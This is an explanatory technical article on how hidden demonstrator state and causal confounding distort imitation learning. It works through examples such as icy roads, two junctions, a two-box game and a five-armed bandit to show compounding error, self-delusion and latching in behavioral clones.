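# Unobserved demonstrator state and causal confounding in the sequential imitation of humans

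## What does an imitator learn from recordings of a person, and what do they leave out?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of another agent, usually a person. Engineers use it for tasks where good performance is easier to show than to define, such as driving a car or handling objects with a robot arm. The person whose behavior is recorded is the demonstrator, the system that later acts in the person's place is the imitator, and the stored observations and actions are the record.

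A recording contains less information than the person had when acting. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers who collect data for a self-driving car. The drivers know the weather forecast, and they slow down in icy conditions even where the ice is not visible. Suppose the car's log contains camera images and speeds but no forecast. It then shows some drivers going slowly on roads that look just like roads where others drove fast, and a car that learns from this log may fail to slow down when it should. The forecast is hidden state, which means something that influenced the demonstrator's actions but is missing from the record.

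Hidden state matters for AI safety because some proposals treat imitated human behavior as a safe default. A quantilizer, for example, samples from the higher-scoring part of a distribution of ordinary human actions, on the reasoning that such actions are rarely catastrophic. This reasoning holds only if the imitator acts as the person would have, and an imitator that lacks information the person had can act differently.

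### From demonstrations to a policy

A demonstration is one recorded run of a task, in which observations alternate with the person's actions. The history at each step is everything recorded before the person acts at that step. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) writes it as hₜ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ), where s is a recorded state and a is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action from the information available, which may be the whole history or only part of it. Widely deployed robot policies often receive only the latest one or two camera frames, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

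Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic form. The engineer splits the demonstrations into pairs of observation oₜ and action aₜ, then looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable by maximizing the sum of log π(aₜ | oₜ) over all pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure used to train a program to label photographs. For a driving policy, the camera image is the photograph and the steering angle is the label. During training, the imitator takes no actions of its own and receives no reward.

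With enough data and a flexible enough model, the clone takes each action as often as the demonstrators did when the recorded inputs looked the same. Suppose one driver in ten on a certain kind of road had heard an ice warning and slowed down. The best possible clone that receives only the current image will slow down one time in ten on such roads, whatever the weather. It will usually drive too fast on an icy day, even though it fits the log perfectly.

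Cloning relies on the assumption that the observations fully explain the demonstrator's actions, so that some function E exists with a = E(o). Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) state this assumption explicitly in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*. It is close to true for lane keeping, which is why cloning works well there.

### Why small errors grow

An imitator's mistakes can change what it sees next, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. If it steers a car slightly wrong, for example, its next view of the road is different. Training covers the situations the demonstrator visited, but a small mistake can carry the imitator into one the demonstrator never met, where its next action is even less reliable. This is usually called compounding error.

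Suppose a task lasts T steps, the clone errs with probability ε at each step, and, in the worst case, it never recovers from an error. An error at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected loss over the whole task is about εT²/2. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this loss. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) gives the same quadratic growth as cloning's worst case, and linear growth for the standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). In DAgger, the imitator acts, the demonstrator provides the right action for each situation the imitator encountered, and the imitator is retrained on the enlarged dataset. This requires someone to be available to do the labeling.

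In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) measured how performance declines as tasks get longer. They used simulated mazes and a form of cloning that already leaves out misleading inputs. With a four-legged robot, the clone reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, which takes about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a large maze, which takes about 700. With a humanoid robot and more than 1,000 steps, it reached 30.8%, but a humanoid is also harder to control, so the last drop is not due to length alone.

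Compounding error is a separate problem from hidden state. It comes from the narrow range of situations in the demonstrations and, as Vuorio and colleagues stress, would occur even if the imitator saw everything the demonstrator saw. In practice, each problem probably makes the other worse. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that the error of cloning grew strongly with task length in experiments on simulated walking robots. Earlier work on similar tasks had found little growth when the clone could represent the expert's policy exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* tentatively attributes the growth more to the clone's inability to represent that policy exactly than to a shortage of data. An imitator that lacks one of the demonstrator's inputs usually can't represent the demonstrator's policy exactly either.

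### Four kinds of hidden state

Zeng and colleagues write that even when human demonstrators try to act only on the current view, they also draw on earlier observations, preferences and other unrecorded information.

Memory is the most familiar case. When someone lifts a mug to wipe the table and then puts it back where it stood, they rely on remembering a position that the current camera frame no longer shows. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) includes a similar task, in which a robot must flip an object over and return it to its original position. Standard tests can miss this problem entirely. In the tasks of *Memory before Goal* (2026), 40.7% of the steps come after a decision that depends on a cue that is no longer visible, while no step in the paper's comparison humanoid benchmarks depends on such a cue.

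People's actions in ordinary demonstrations also depend on the past. Lazzati and colleagues trained a policy on human demonstrations of 90 simulated manipulation tasks and found that the camera image from ten steps earlier best predicted the person's action at a given moment. If the people had been reacting to the current image alone, no older image could have predicted their actions better.

Recordings also leave out the person's intention. When a driver approaches an intersection, the camera image doesn't show whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, because that depends on where the driver wants to go. Codevilla and colleagues quote an early report that a road-following network at a fork could output two widely different directions at once, and that the steering often swung between them. Even if a network settled on one road, it would have no input indicating which one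 the passenger wanted. Codevilla and colleagues therefore write the action as a = E(o, h), where h is the driver's internal state, and supply part of h as a recorded command such as "turn right at the next intersection".

Recordings can also leave out what the demonstrator perceives or knows about the world, such as the ice forecast or the sound of a car horn. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, note that human drivers use their hearing, especially in dangerous moments, while self-driving cars rely on cameras or lidar (laser ranging). A car without a microphone could learn to associate the driver's reaction with whatever happened to be in view when the horn sounded.

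In all these cases the demonstrator had something that the imitator lacks, but neither of them sees a disturbance. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) describes a pilot who tries to fly a small drone in a straight line through persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone to the left of the line and then keeps turning its recorded heading further left. The recorded action is the pilot's intended action plus the push of the wind, so in the log, being left of the line goes with heading left, although the pilot never chose to turn that way. A clone can therefore learn to turn left whenever it is left of the line, which takes it even further off course than the pilot went.

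One situation can contain more than one kind of unrecorded influence. In Shao and colleagues' example of airline ticket prices, the people who set the profit margins know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the dataset leaves out. The final price also depends on operating costs that they did not know when they set the margin. An imitator should recover as much as it can of the influence of the seasonal patterns and events, and remove the influence of the operating costs. Both appear in the data as price variation that the recorded variables do not explain.

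### Causal diagrams, and seeing versus setting

A causal diagram lets us say precisely what goes wrong in these cases. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first may be an input to the process that determines the second. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that an arrow only allows for an influence. The diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, because each one rules an influence out.

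In the icy road example, Vuorio and colleagues represent the ice and the driver's knowledge of it as a single variable that stays constant for the whole trip. One arrow runs from ice to speed, because the driver slows down for it. Another runs from ice to the car's next state, because ice changes how the tires grip. The current state has arrows to speed and to the next state, and speed has an arrow to the next state. Ice is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate beyond any effect that one has on the other. A log of such trips might well show more skids among slow cars than among fast ones, even though slowing down prevents skids.

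An imitator can go wrong by treating an action it has observed as if it had set that action itself. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates this with an invented hockey player. The player is healthy with probability 1/2, and so is the opposing goalie. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalie is not healthy. If a coach who cannot observe the player's health sees a shot from close range, the player must be healthy, so the chance of a goal is the chance that the goalie is not healthy, which is 1/2. If the coach instead orders a shot from close range, the order carries no information about the player's health. The player is then healthy with probability 1/2, so the chance of a goal is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

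Setting an action from outside in this way is an intervention, written do(a). On the diagram, it means erasing every arrow into the action, fixing the action's value and leaving everything else unchanged. If the coach could see that the player was healthy, a shot the coach observed and a shot the coach ordered would both succeed half the time. Schulte and Poupart prove the general result that, for an observer who sees all the direct causes of an action, observing the action and setting it lead to the same predictions.

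Confounding can also reverse the ranking of two treatments. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else, and age also lowers the chance of recovery. With one set of numbers in their model, 37.5% of the patients who get B recover, and none of those who get A do. Yet 40% of all patients would recover if everyone got A, and only 30% if everyone got B.

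When the imitator drives, the arrow from ice to speed disappears, because the imitator never heard the forecast. Arrows from whatever parts of the history the imitator uses now point to speed instead. The arrow from ice to the car's next state stays, because the road is as slippery as before. A low speed was evidence of ice when the driver chose it, but the imitator's own speed is not evidence about the weather. An imitator that still treats it as evidence commits the error called self-delusion.

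### Open and blocked paths

In larger diagrams, we need a rule called d-separation (the d is for "directional") to work out which variables carry information about which others. An example with three variables (ice, speed and skidding) is enough to show how it works.

Suppose first that the driver slows for ice and that skidding depends only on ice. The path speed ← ice → skidding is open, so someone who has only the log should expect a skid to be more likely when the speed is low. Once they know whether there was ice, the path is blocked, and knowing the speed doesn't help them predict a skid. Now suppose that the imitator chooses a speed without knowing the weather, and that speed does affect skidding. The path becomes speed → skidding ← ice. Skidding is now a collider because both arrows point into it, and a collider blocks a path unless it is observed. Knowing only the speed therefore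 doesn't help predict ice. But if the car skids at a very low speed, ice is the likely cause, whereas a skid at high speed can be explained without ice. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) calls this effect "explaining away", since finding one cause of a common effect makes the other less likely.

A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set in every distribution that fits the diagram.

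An extra input can harm an imitator as well as help it. In the mazes of Tagor and colleagues, the expert knows which way the robot is facing, while the imitator has a compass instead. A hidden wind disturbs both the compass and the robot's chances of reaching the goal. The compass reading is a collider because both wind and orientation affect it. An imitator that uses the reading opens the path action ← orientation → compass ← wind → outcome, and it may learn, for example, to turn right whenever the needle points east. When the wind changes, the robot turns into walls. Robots trained with imitation methods that used every recorded variable, including the compass, almost never reached the goal.

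## Which hidden human states distort imitation, and which only call for a longer history?

An imitator that receives the whole history of a drive, rather than only the latest camera frame, can reproduce the behavior of drivers whose destinations were not recorded, including how often they take each route. A longer history does not do the same for drivers who knew about ice, because ice affects how the car responds as well as what the driver does, while a destination affects only what the driver does. Even an imitator whose drives match the recorded ones perfectly can leave passengers in the wrong place, so whether a longer history is enough also depends on what the imitator has to match.

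### The record, the outcome and the person's policy

One possible goal for an imitator is to match the record, which means that, acting alone, it produces every sequence of observations and actions as often as the demonstrator did. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that ordinary cloning already fits whole sequences, although it trains on one action at a time. Maximizing the sum of the actions' log-probabilities selects the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most probable.

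Foster and colleagues also bound the remaining error. Suppose the engineer has n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. With probability 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the imitator's runs and the expert's runs is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. This squared distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.034. The bound holds only if the candidate policies receive every input that the expert's policy uses.

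Another target is the outcome, which can depend on things the record leaves out. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward at each step as r(s, a, c), where c is a context that the expert sees and the imitator doesn't. The paper's average imitation gap is the expert's expected reward per step minus the imitator's. The imitator sees neither c nor the reward, so it can't measure its gap from the record.

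An engineer may instead want the person's own policy, which is how the person would respond if placed in a given situation. The recorded action can differ from that response. In their paper on the drone pilot in the wind, Swamy and colleagues distinguish E[a | s], the average recorded action in state s, from E[a | do(s)], the average action the pilot would choose if someone put the drone in state s. Cloning estimates E[a | s]. The same problem arises when a person steers with an assistance system and the log stores only the resulting steering, because a clone then learns their combined behavior.

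### When the hidden variable influences only the actions

Let c be the hidden variable, drawn with probability p(c) before the run starts. The person takes action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ, c), where hₜ is again the history. Suppose that c has no influence on the world except through the actions. The next observation then has probability p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), without c. Multiplying everything together and summing over c gives the probability of a recorded run τ:

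p(τ) = W(τ) × Σ_c p(c) · π(a₁ | h₁, c) · π(a₂ | h₂, c) ⋯ π(a_T | h_T, c)

W(τ) is the product of the environment terms, p(o₁) · p(o₂ | h₁, a₁) ⋯ p(o_T | h_{T−1}, a_{T−1}). It factors out of the sum because none of its terms contains c.

Now write Gₜ for the same sum cut off after t actions, with G₀ = 1. The probability that a recorded run begins with history hₜ and then action aₜ is Gₜ times the environment terms so far. The probability that it begins with hₜ alone is Gₜ₋₁ times the same environment terms. Dividing one by the other, we find that the person takes aₜ after hₜ with probability Gₜ/Gₜ₋₁. A clone with the full history and unlimited data learns exactly this ratio. When it acts for itself, the probability that it produces the run τ is

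W(τ) × (G₁/G₀) × (G₂/G₁) × ⋯ × (G_T/G_{T−1}) = W(τ) × G_T = p(τ)

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the clone reproduces the recorded distribution exactly, without access to c. The cancellation still works if the person changes their mind along the way, even in response to something the camera recorded, because c then becomes a list of intentions.

The argument breaks down if c also influences the observations. Each environment term becomes p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, c), and the probability of a run by the person is

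Σ_c p(c) · p(o₁ | c) · π(a₁ | h₁, c) · p(o₂ | h₁, a₁, c) · π(a₂ | h₂, c) ⋯

The imitator chooses with some probability q(aₜ | hₜ) that doesn't contain c, so its actions come out of the sum and the environment terms stay inside:

q(a₁ | h₁) · q(a₂ | h₂) ⋯ × Σ_c p(c) · p(o₁ | c) · p(o₂ | h₁, a₁, c) ⋯

Swamy and colleagues start from the same two expressions. On the icy road, for example, the imitator's speed can depend on the ice only through evidence of it in the history so far.

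The two expressions still agree if the person's choices don't depend on c, because the action terms then come out of both sums. Weather that neither the driver nor the camera can detect, for example, doesn't affect the match. The expressions also agree if the recorded observations always reveal c before it matters. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, note that many domains have observations rich enough to identify the task, which limits the problem. They conclude that one can't in general imitate an expert by sampling the next action from p(action | history), but that the method is safe when the sequence has no hidden confounder.

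The drone example shows how much reproducing a pilot's recorded flights can differ from recovering the pilot's intent. In Swamy and colleagues' model, the wind affects the drone's position only through the recorded heading. Vuorio and colleagues contrast this with their own setting, where the hidden variable also affects the dynamics. The cancellation argument therefore applies to the drone, with the sequence of gusts as c. In still air, a clone with the full history would reproduce the recorded flights exactly, including the swerves, rather than the flights the pilot intended.

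### A person who goes left twice or right twice

A person passes two junctions that look identical. Before setting out, they choose left or right with equal probability, and they turn that way at both junctions. Half of the recorded sequences are therefore LL and half are RR.

A memoryless clone, which sees only the current junction, learns that people turn left there half the time. It therefore chooses left or right with equal probability at each junction, producing LL, LR, RL and RR a quarter of the time each. Its turns have the right frequencies at each junction, but half of its walks follow routes that no person ever took.

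A clone given the history also chooses L or R with equal probability at the first junction. At the second, it repeats its first turn, because in the demonstrations L always followed L and R always followed R. It produces LL half the time and RR half the time, as the derivation predicts.

Now suppose that only one side is correct, the person knew which, and each correct turn earns one point. If nobody records the points, the record is the same as before and the clone with history still matches it exactly. But the person scores 2 on every walk, while this clone scores 2 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 1. The memoryless clone also averages 1. If the task needs only one correct turn, the memoryless clone does better. It succeeds in three walks out of four because it often tries both sides, while the clone with history succeeds in two out of four.

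Knowing the person's policy, "take the side you know to be right", wouldn't help here, because an imitator could learn it perfectly without finding out which side is right today.

Suppose next that a light shows after each turn whether it was correct, and that the camera records the light. The hidden variable now influences an observation. In the record the light is green after every turn, but it is red after half of the clone's first turns, so the clone's runs no longer match the record. Because no demonstration contains a red light, the data don't determine what the clone does after one.

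The light also lets an imitator perform better. A policy that switches sides after a red light is correct from the second turn on. Over T turns it loses half a point on average, so its average imitation gap is 1/(2T), which is 0.25 for two turns and 0.005 for a hundred. Swamy and colleagues use the limit of this gap as their standard, so early mistakes don't count if the imitator learns from them. But the switching policy succeeds by producing walks such as LR, which the person never took. When the demonstrator knows something the imitator can't observe, the imitator may have to act differently from the demonstrations to match their outcome.

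### Demonstrators who depend on the past

A demonstrator is Markovian if their action depends only on the current state, and non-Markovian if it also depends on what came before. Zeng and colleagues count someone who only keeps track of time as non-Markovian. Memory of recorded events is the easiest hidden state to handle. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) writes it as a task state zₜ = φ(hₜ), a summary of the history such as a cue that has since disappeared or the number of repetitions completed. Two histories can end in the same camera image and still require incompatible actions. But a clone that receives the whole history can compute zₜ, so with enough data it can match the record, the outcome and the person's policy together. Memory of something that happened before the recording began is harder to handle because the history doesn't contain it. It behaves like an intention if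 it influences only the person's actions, and like the ice forecast if it concerns something that also affects the world.

A clone without memory can still reproduce much of what a history-dependent demonstrator does. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that for practically any history-dependent policy there is a memoryless one with the same state-action frequencies, summed over the run. The proof requires that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In each state, the memoryless policy takes each action as often as the original did, which is also what cloning from the current state learns. If the reward depends only on recorded states and actions, the two policies have the same expected reward.

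The sequences can nevertheless be very different. Laroche and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop", in which the original policy continues exactly n times before stopping. With n = 9 and no discounting, the memoryless policy continues with probability 9/10 at every step. Its runs also last ten steps on average, but one in ten ends at the first step, and only about 4% have the right length. Giving the clone a step counter would solve this completely, but it wouldn't help with the two junctions, where the clone needs to know which way it went.

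Policies with the same average reward can also differ in risk. Suppose each left turn in the junction example earns a point, whichever side the person intended. The person then gets 2 or 0, while the memoryless clone gets 1 half the time. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, compare distributions of total reward by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average shift in the totals that turns one distribution into the other. Between the person and the clone, it is 0.5. They prove that in some three-step tasks, every memoryless policy is at least 0.5 from the expert. If the engineer knows the reward, a policy that sees the current state, the step number and the reward collected so far can match the expert's distribution exactly. After the first junction, for instance, a total of 1 means that the clone went left. The amount of history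 an imitator needs therefore depends on whether it has to match the average reward or the whole distribution.

Reproducing every detail can require a very large number of demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli construct cases with S states and H steps in which any algorithm given (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations has an expected error of at least 0.18 in total variation, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if it only has to match the probabilities of the totals. With 11 states and 7 steps, the formula gives 999,999 demonstrations. This is compatible with the bound of Foster and colleagues, because the number of possible history-based policies and the term log |Π| can both grow enormously with the length of the task.

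People's dependence on the past is often simpler than these worst cases. Robot policies commonly use action chunking, which means predicting several actions at once. At the first junction, a chunking clone could output both turns together, so it would produce only LL and RR, without any history as input. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) finds that chunking captures such dependencies better but makes the robot slower to react to unexpected states. For example, the clone would ignore a red light between the two turns. In the simulated manipulation tasks of Lazzati and colleagues, a policy that predicts a single action from a delayed observation fit the human demonstrations as well as chunking did and succeeded at least as often. This suggests much of what a memoryless clone misses in these tasks is closer to a time lag than to a long-held plan.

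The current state can also reveal a choice the person made earlier. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) discuss demonstrators who pass an obstacle on the left or the right and commit to one side. Once a robot is well to the left of the obstacle, its position shows which way it is going. Before that, while both choices are still open, a clone may switch between them until it hits the obstacle. They note that this commitment makes it hard even to define the "expert policy", so they aim instead to match the distribution of actions given recent states, averaged over everything earlier. Their main guarantee covers the distribution of states and actions at each time step, and they need stronger conditions to match the joint distribution of actions over a whole run.

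### Where a complete history stops being enough

The exact match requires the full history, or at least every part of it that still bears on the person's choice. *Chronos* (2026) likewise notes that cloning from a fixed window is valid only if the window contains everything relevant to the expert's decision. If fifty identical frames separate the two junctions and the clone sees only the last sixteen, its choice at each junction is again a coin toss. But simply lengthening the window can hurt performance. In the experiments of *Gated Memory Policy*, a robot policy with 120 steps of history did significantly worse on tasks that need no memory than policies with 16 steps or none.

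A demonstrator's intention distorts imitation if it depends on hidden facts that also affect the outcome. Suppose that in two towns, drivers at a fork go left half the time and right half the time, and always find the road clear. In the first town, both roads are always open and the drivers choose by destination. In the second, one of the roads is blocked each day, and the drivers hear on the radio which one. The logs from the two towns are identical. A clone trained on either log picks each road half the time, so it always finds a clear road in the first town but meets a roadblock half the time in the second.

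We couldn't tell which town the logs came from by collecting more of the same kind. Ortega and colleagues similarly conclude that a fixed training dataset, even one that contains every possible sequence, is insufficient without assumptions about the hidden variable. In terms of causal diagrams, the drivers' outcome is not imitable, because no policy computed from the record matches it in both towns.

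Even in the town with open roads, if half the passengers want to go left at the fork and half want to go right, a clone that reproduces the log takes half of them the wrong way. A longer history doesn't help, because the history before the fork contains nothing about the destination, but a recorded turn command does, like the one Codevilla and colleagues supply.

The derivation also assumes that the imitator takes every action. If a person makes the first turn and the imitator makes the second, this causes no error, because the first turn shows what the person intended. But if the imitator makes the first turn and the person makes the second, the person's intention becomes a confounder, because it influences a turn that the imitator now observes. In the record, a left turn is always followed by another left turn, but after a left turn that the imitator chose by coin toss, the person goes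 left only half the time.

Ortega and colleagues describe the same situation in text. A person writes the first word, a language model writes the second, the person writes the third, and the model predicts the fourth. The person's intentions or emotional state shape the words they write, but the model's own word carries no information about them. If the model predicts as though the person had written all three words, it makes the error called self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues expect this error to be small when the person's words make the intention clear, but it can be large when those words are ambiguous and the model cannot find out more.

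## Why does an imitator treat its own guesses as evidence?

Every action in the demonstrations came from someone who knew the hidden state, so an imitator learns to treat actions as evidence of that state. When the imitator acts, it treats its own guesses as evidence too, an error called self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues isolate this error in a game with two boxes.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the record learns that people open each box half the time and always find the prize. Both predictions are correct as long as the demonstrator opens the box.

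Now the model has to choose a box, and it picks box 1 at random. The demonstrator opened box 1 only when the prize was in it, so the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being there. The true probability is 1/2. If the model had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to the prize being in box 2.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. It leaves the probabilities of the two arrangements at 1/2 each, so the chance of a prize is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. This relies on knowing that someone filled the boxes before the choice. If a host instead filled them afterwards and always put the prize in the chosen box, the record would look the same, but the model's certainty would be justified.

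The error arises because the position of the prize affects both the demonstrator's choice and what is in the box. It doesn't arise with the person who goes left twice or right twice, because that person's intention affects only the turns.

### Two posteriors that differ in one term

Let c again be the hidden variable. The posterior is the probability of each value of c, given what has happened so far. If every action in the history came from the demonstrator, it is

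p(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) × ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | hᵢ, c) · p(oᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ, aᵢ, c)

If the actions came from an imitator that doesn't know c, it is

p(c | hₜ, with all actions set by do) ∝ p(c) × ∏ᵢ p(oᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ, aᵢ, c)

The products run over all past steps, and ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to 1 over the values of c. For simplicity, we assume the first observation carries no information about c. The two formulas differ only in the term π(aᵢ | hᵢ, c), the probability that the demonstrator would have taken the action that the imitator took.

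The conditional policy averages the demonstrator's policy π(a | hₜ, c) over c using the first posterior, and the interventional policy averages it using the second. Ortega and colleagues point out that the interventional policy is the same as Thompson sampling, an old method for learning by trial and error. At each step, Thompson sampling draws a value of c from the posterior, acts as the demonstrator would if that value were true, and updates the posterior on the result.

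Cloning with the full history converges to the conditional policy, because that policy describes how the recorded actions depend on the history. More data or a larger network doesn't help, because it only brings the clone closer to that policy.

A planner can make a similar error by conditioning on the desired result. Suppose an engineer uses a model of the drivers' log to find which speeds went with early arrivals. Most early arrivals were on dry days, so the model outputs a high speed, whatever the weather is today. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing a goal is itself an action, so it carries no information about the hidden state either.

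### One unrewarded pull

In the two-box game, the imitator's false certainty affects only a prediction. To study how it affects later choices, Ortega and colleagues use a five-armed bandit, a standard test problem named after slot machines. One arm, chosen at random for each run, pays a reward with probability 0.75, and the other four each pay with probability 0.25. The demonstrator knows which arm is best, pulls it with probability 0.6 and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1.

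Suppose the imitator first pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. All arms have the same prior probability of 0.2, so the prior cancels. Under the conditional posterior, arm 3 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and each of the other four gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that arm 3 is the best therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.15/0.45, or about 0.33, even though it paid nothing. Under the interventional posterior, the weights are 0.25 for arm 3 and 0.75 for each other arm, so the probability falls to 0.25/3.25, or about 0.08.

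Further failures of the same arm drive the two posteriors apart:

| Unrewarded pulls in a row | Conditional probability that the arm is best | Interventional probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

The demonstrator is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a pull is only three times as likely to go unrewarded if the arm is not the best. An imitator that conditions on its own pulls as if the demonstrator had made them therefore doubles the odds that an arm is the best, against each of the others, every time it pulls that arm and gets no reward. Repeating a past action indefinitely in this way is called latching.

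Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each policy. In one conditional run, the imitator pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although only 5 of the 20 pulls gave a reward. In another, it also pulled mostly a wrong arm, and in the third it happened to settle on the best one. In all three interventional runs, it tried several arms and then mostly pulled the best one.

These runs come from exact calculations, but trained networks behave the same way. Vuorio and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which has memory, to clone the demonstrator in this bandit. They generated new demonstrations for every training update, so the network couldn't overfit a small dataset. On the demonstrator's runs, it chose the best arm about as often as the exact conditional policy did. When it acted on its own, it also matched the conditional policy closely, and so did much worse than the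 demonstrator.

### When does the clone escape?

In their paper on unobserved contexts, Swamy and colleagues used a similar five-armed bandit and varied how often the demonstrator picks a wrong arm and how often the feedback after a pull is false. For each setting they ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps and checked whether the imitator ended up making more mistakes than the demonstrator. The interventional policy matched the demonstrator at every setting except the one where the feedback is false half the time, which makes it uninformative. The conditional policy matched the demonstrator at some settings and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between them. At one of the settings where it failed, it was right in only a fifth of the trials, no better than picking an arm at random and keeping it.

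A short calculation shows where such a boundary comes from. Suppose the clone is almost certain of a wrong arm. It then pulls that arm as often as the demonstrator pulls the best one. Let p be the demonstrator's chance of pulling the best arm, q the chance of pulling each other arm, and r the chance that the best arm pays, while the other arms pay with probability 1 − r. On average, each step changes the log-odds of the wrong arm against the best arm by

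(p − q) · ln(p/q) − (p + q) · (2r − 1) · ln(r/(1 − r))

The term before the minus sign comes from the clone's own actions, and the term after it comes from the rewards. With p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and r = 0.75, the result is 0.90 − 0.38, or about 0.51. Because this is positive, the clone tends to become more certain of the wrong arm even though the rewards are evidence against it. Above r ≈ 0.86 the result is negative, and the clone eventually abandons the wrong arm. A small change in r can thus determine whether the clone recovers or stays wrong forever. The interventional policy has no action term, so it always abandons the wrong arm eventually unless r is exactly 1/2.

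By the same formula, a more reliable demonstrator makes latching more likely. The clone recovers once r exceeds about 0.73 if the demonstrator picks the best arm 40% of the time, but r has to exceed about 0.97 if the demonstrator picks it 90% of the time. Swamy and colleagues also found that the conditional policy succeeded over a wider range of feedback quality when the demonstrator made more mistakes. Vuorio and colleagues mapped the whole range, from a demonstrator who is always right to one who chooses at random, and found that the conditional policy matched the demonstrator only where the demonstrator was noisier than the environment.

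The delusion is thus small when observations quickly reveal the hidden state, or when the demonstrator's actions carry little information about it. It is large when a consistent demonstrator acts in a noisy environment. Vuorio and colleagues add the case of a hidden variable that always affects the demonstrator but affects the environment only in some places. For example, ice might make drivers slow down for the whole trip but make the tires slip only on a few bends. A clone that starts out fast could then treat its own speed as evidence that there is no ice, and it may see no evidence to the contrary until the first slippery bend.

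These calculations assume that the hidden variable stays the same for the whole run, so evidence about it accumulates. Swamy and colleagues note that if the variable keeps changing and each value affects only one step, the history contains no information about the current value. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies an intermediate case, where an unrecorded, changing state, such as the expert's beliefs, affects the action one step later. Earlier noisy measurements then still carry some information about the state that affects the current action.

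### What interaction guarantees

Swamy and colleagues prove bounds on the average imitation gap per step as runs become infinitely long. The bounds depend on whether the learner interacts with anything during training.

If the imitator can ask the demonstrator for the right action in situations the imitator has reached, the gap is at most ε·H. Here ε is the long-run mismatch between the imitator's and the demonstrator's actions, measured on the imitator's own runs. H is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the imitator can try out actions in the environment but can't ask the demonstrator, the gap is at most the long-run mismatch between the rewards the two would collect, in the worst case over a set of possible reward functions. Early errors don't affect either bound, because a finite number of them doesn't change an infinitely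 long average.

For cloning, the per-step bound is the sum of the errors at all steps, measured on the demonstrator's runs. An early error can spoil the rest of the run, so a longer run doesn't average it out. Suppose the error on the demonstrator's runs is 0.1 at each of the first ten steps and 0 after that. The bound for cloning is then 1 per step, however long the run is. If a learner that asks the demonstrator has the same errors on its own runs, its bound approaches 0 as the run gets longer.

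Swamy and colleagues also give a lower bound, because an upper bound doesn't prove that cloning actually does this badly. Their example is an imitator that walks along a cliff. At step t it falls with probability 1/(t + 1), and after a fall it gets no reward. The error at each step shrinks to zero, but the sum of the errors is infinite. The chance of still being on the path after t steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1), which is 1% after 99 steps. The paper's formula adds up the chances as if the imitator could fall more than once, so it gives a larger gap than is possible, but the imitator still loses nearly all the reward. This example has no hidden state, so it shows only that a clone's early errors can be permanent. The evidence that self-delusion makes them permanent comes from the bandit.

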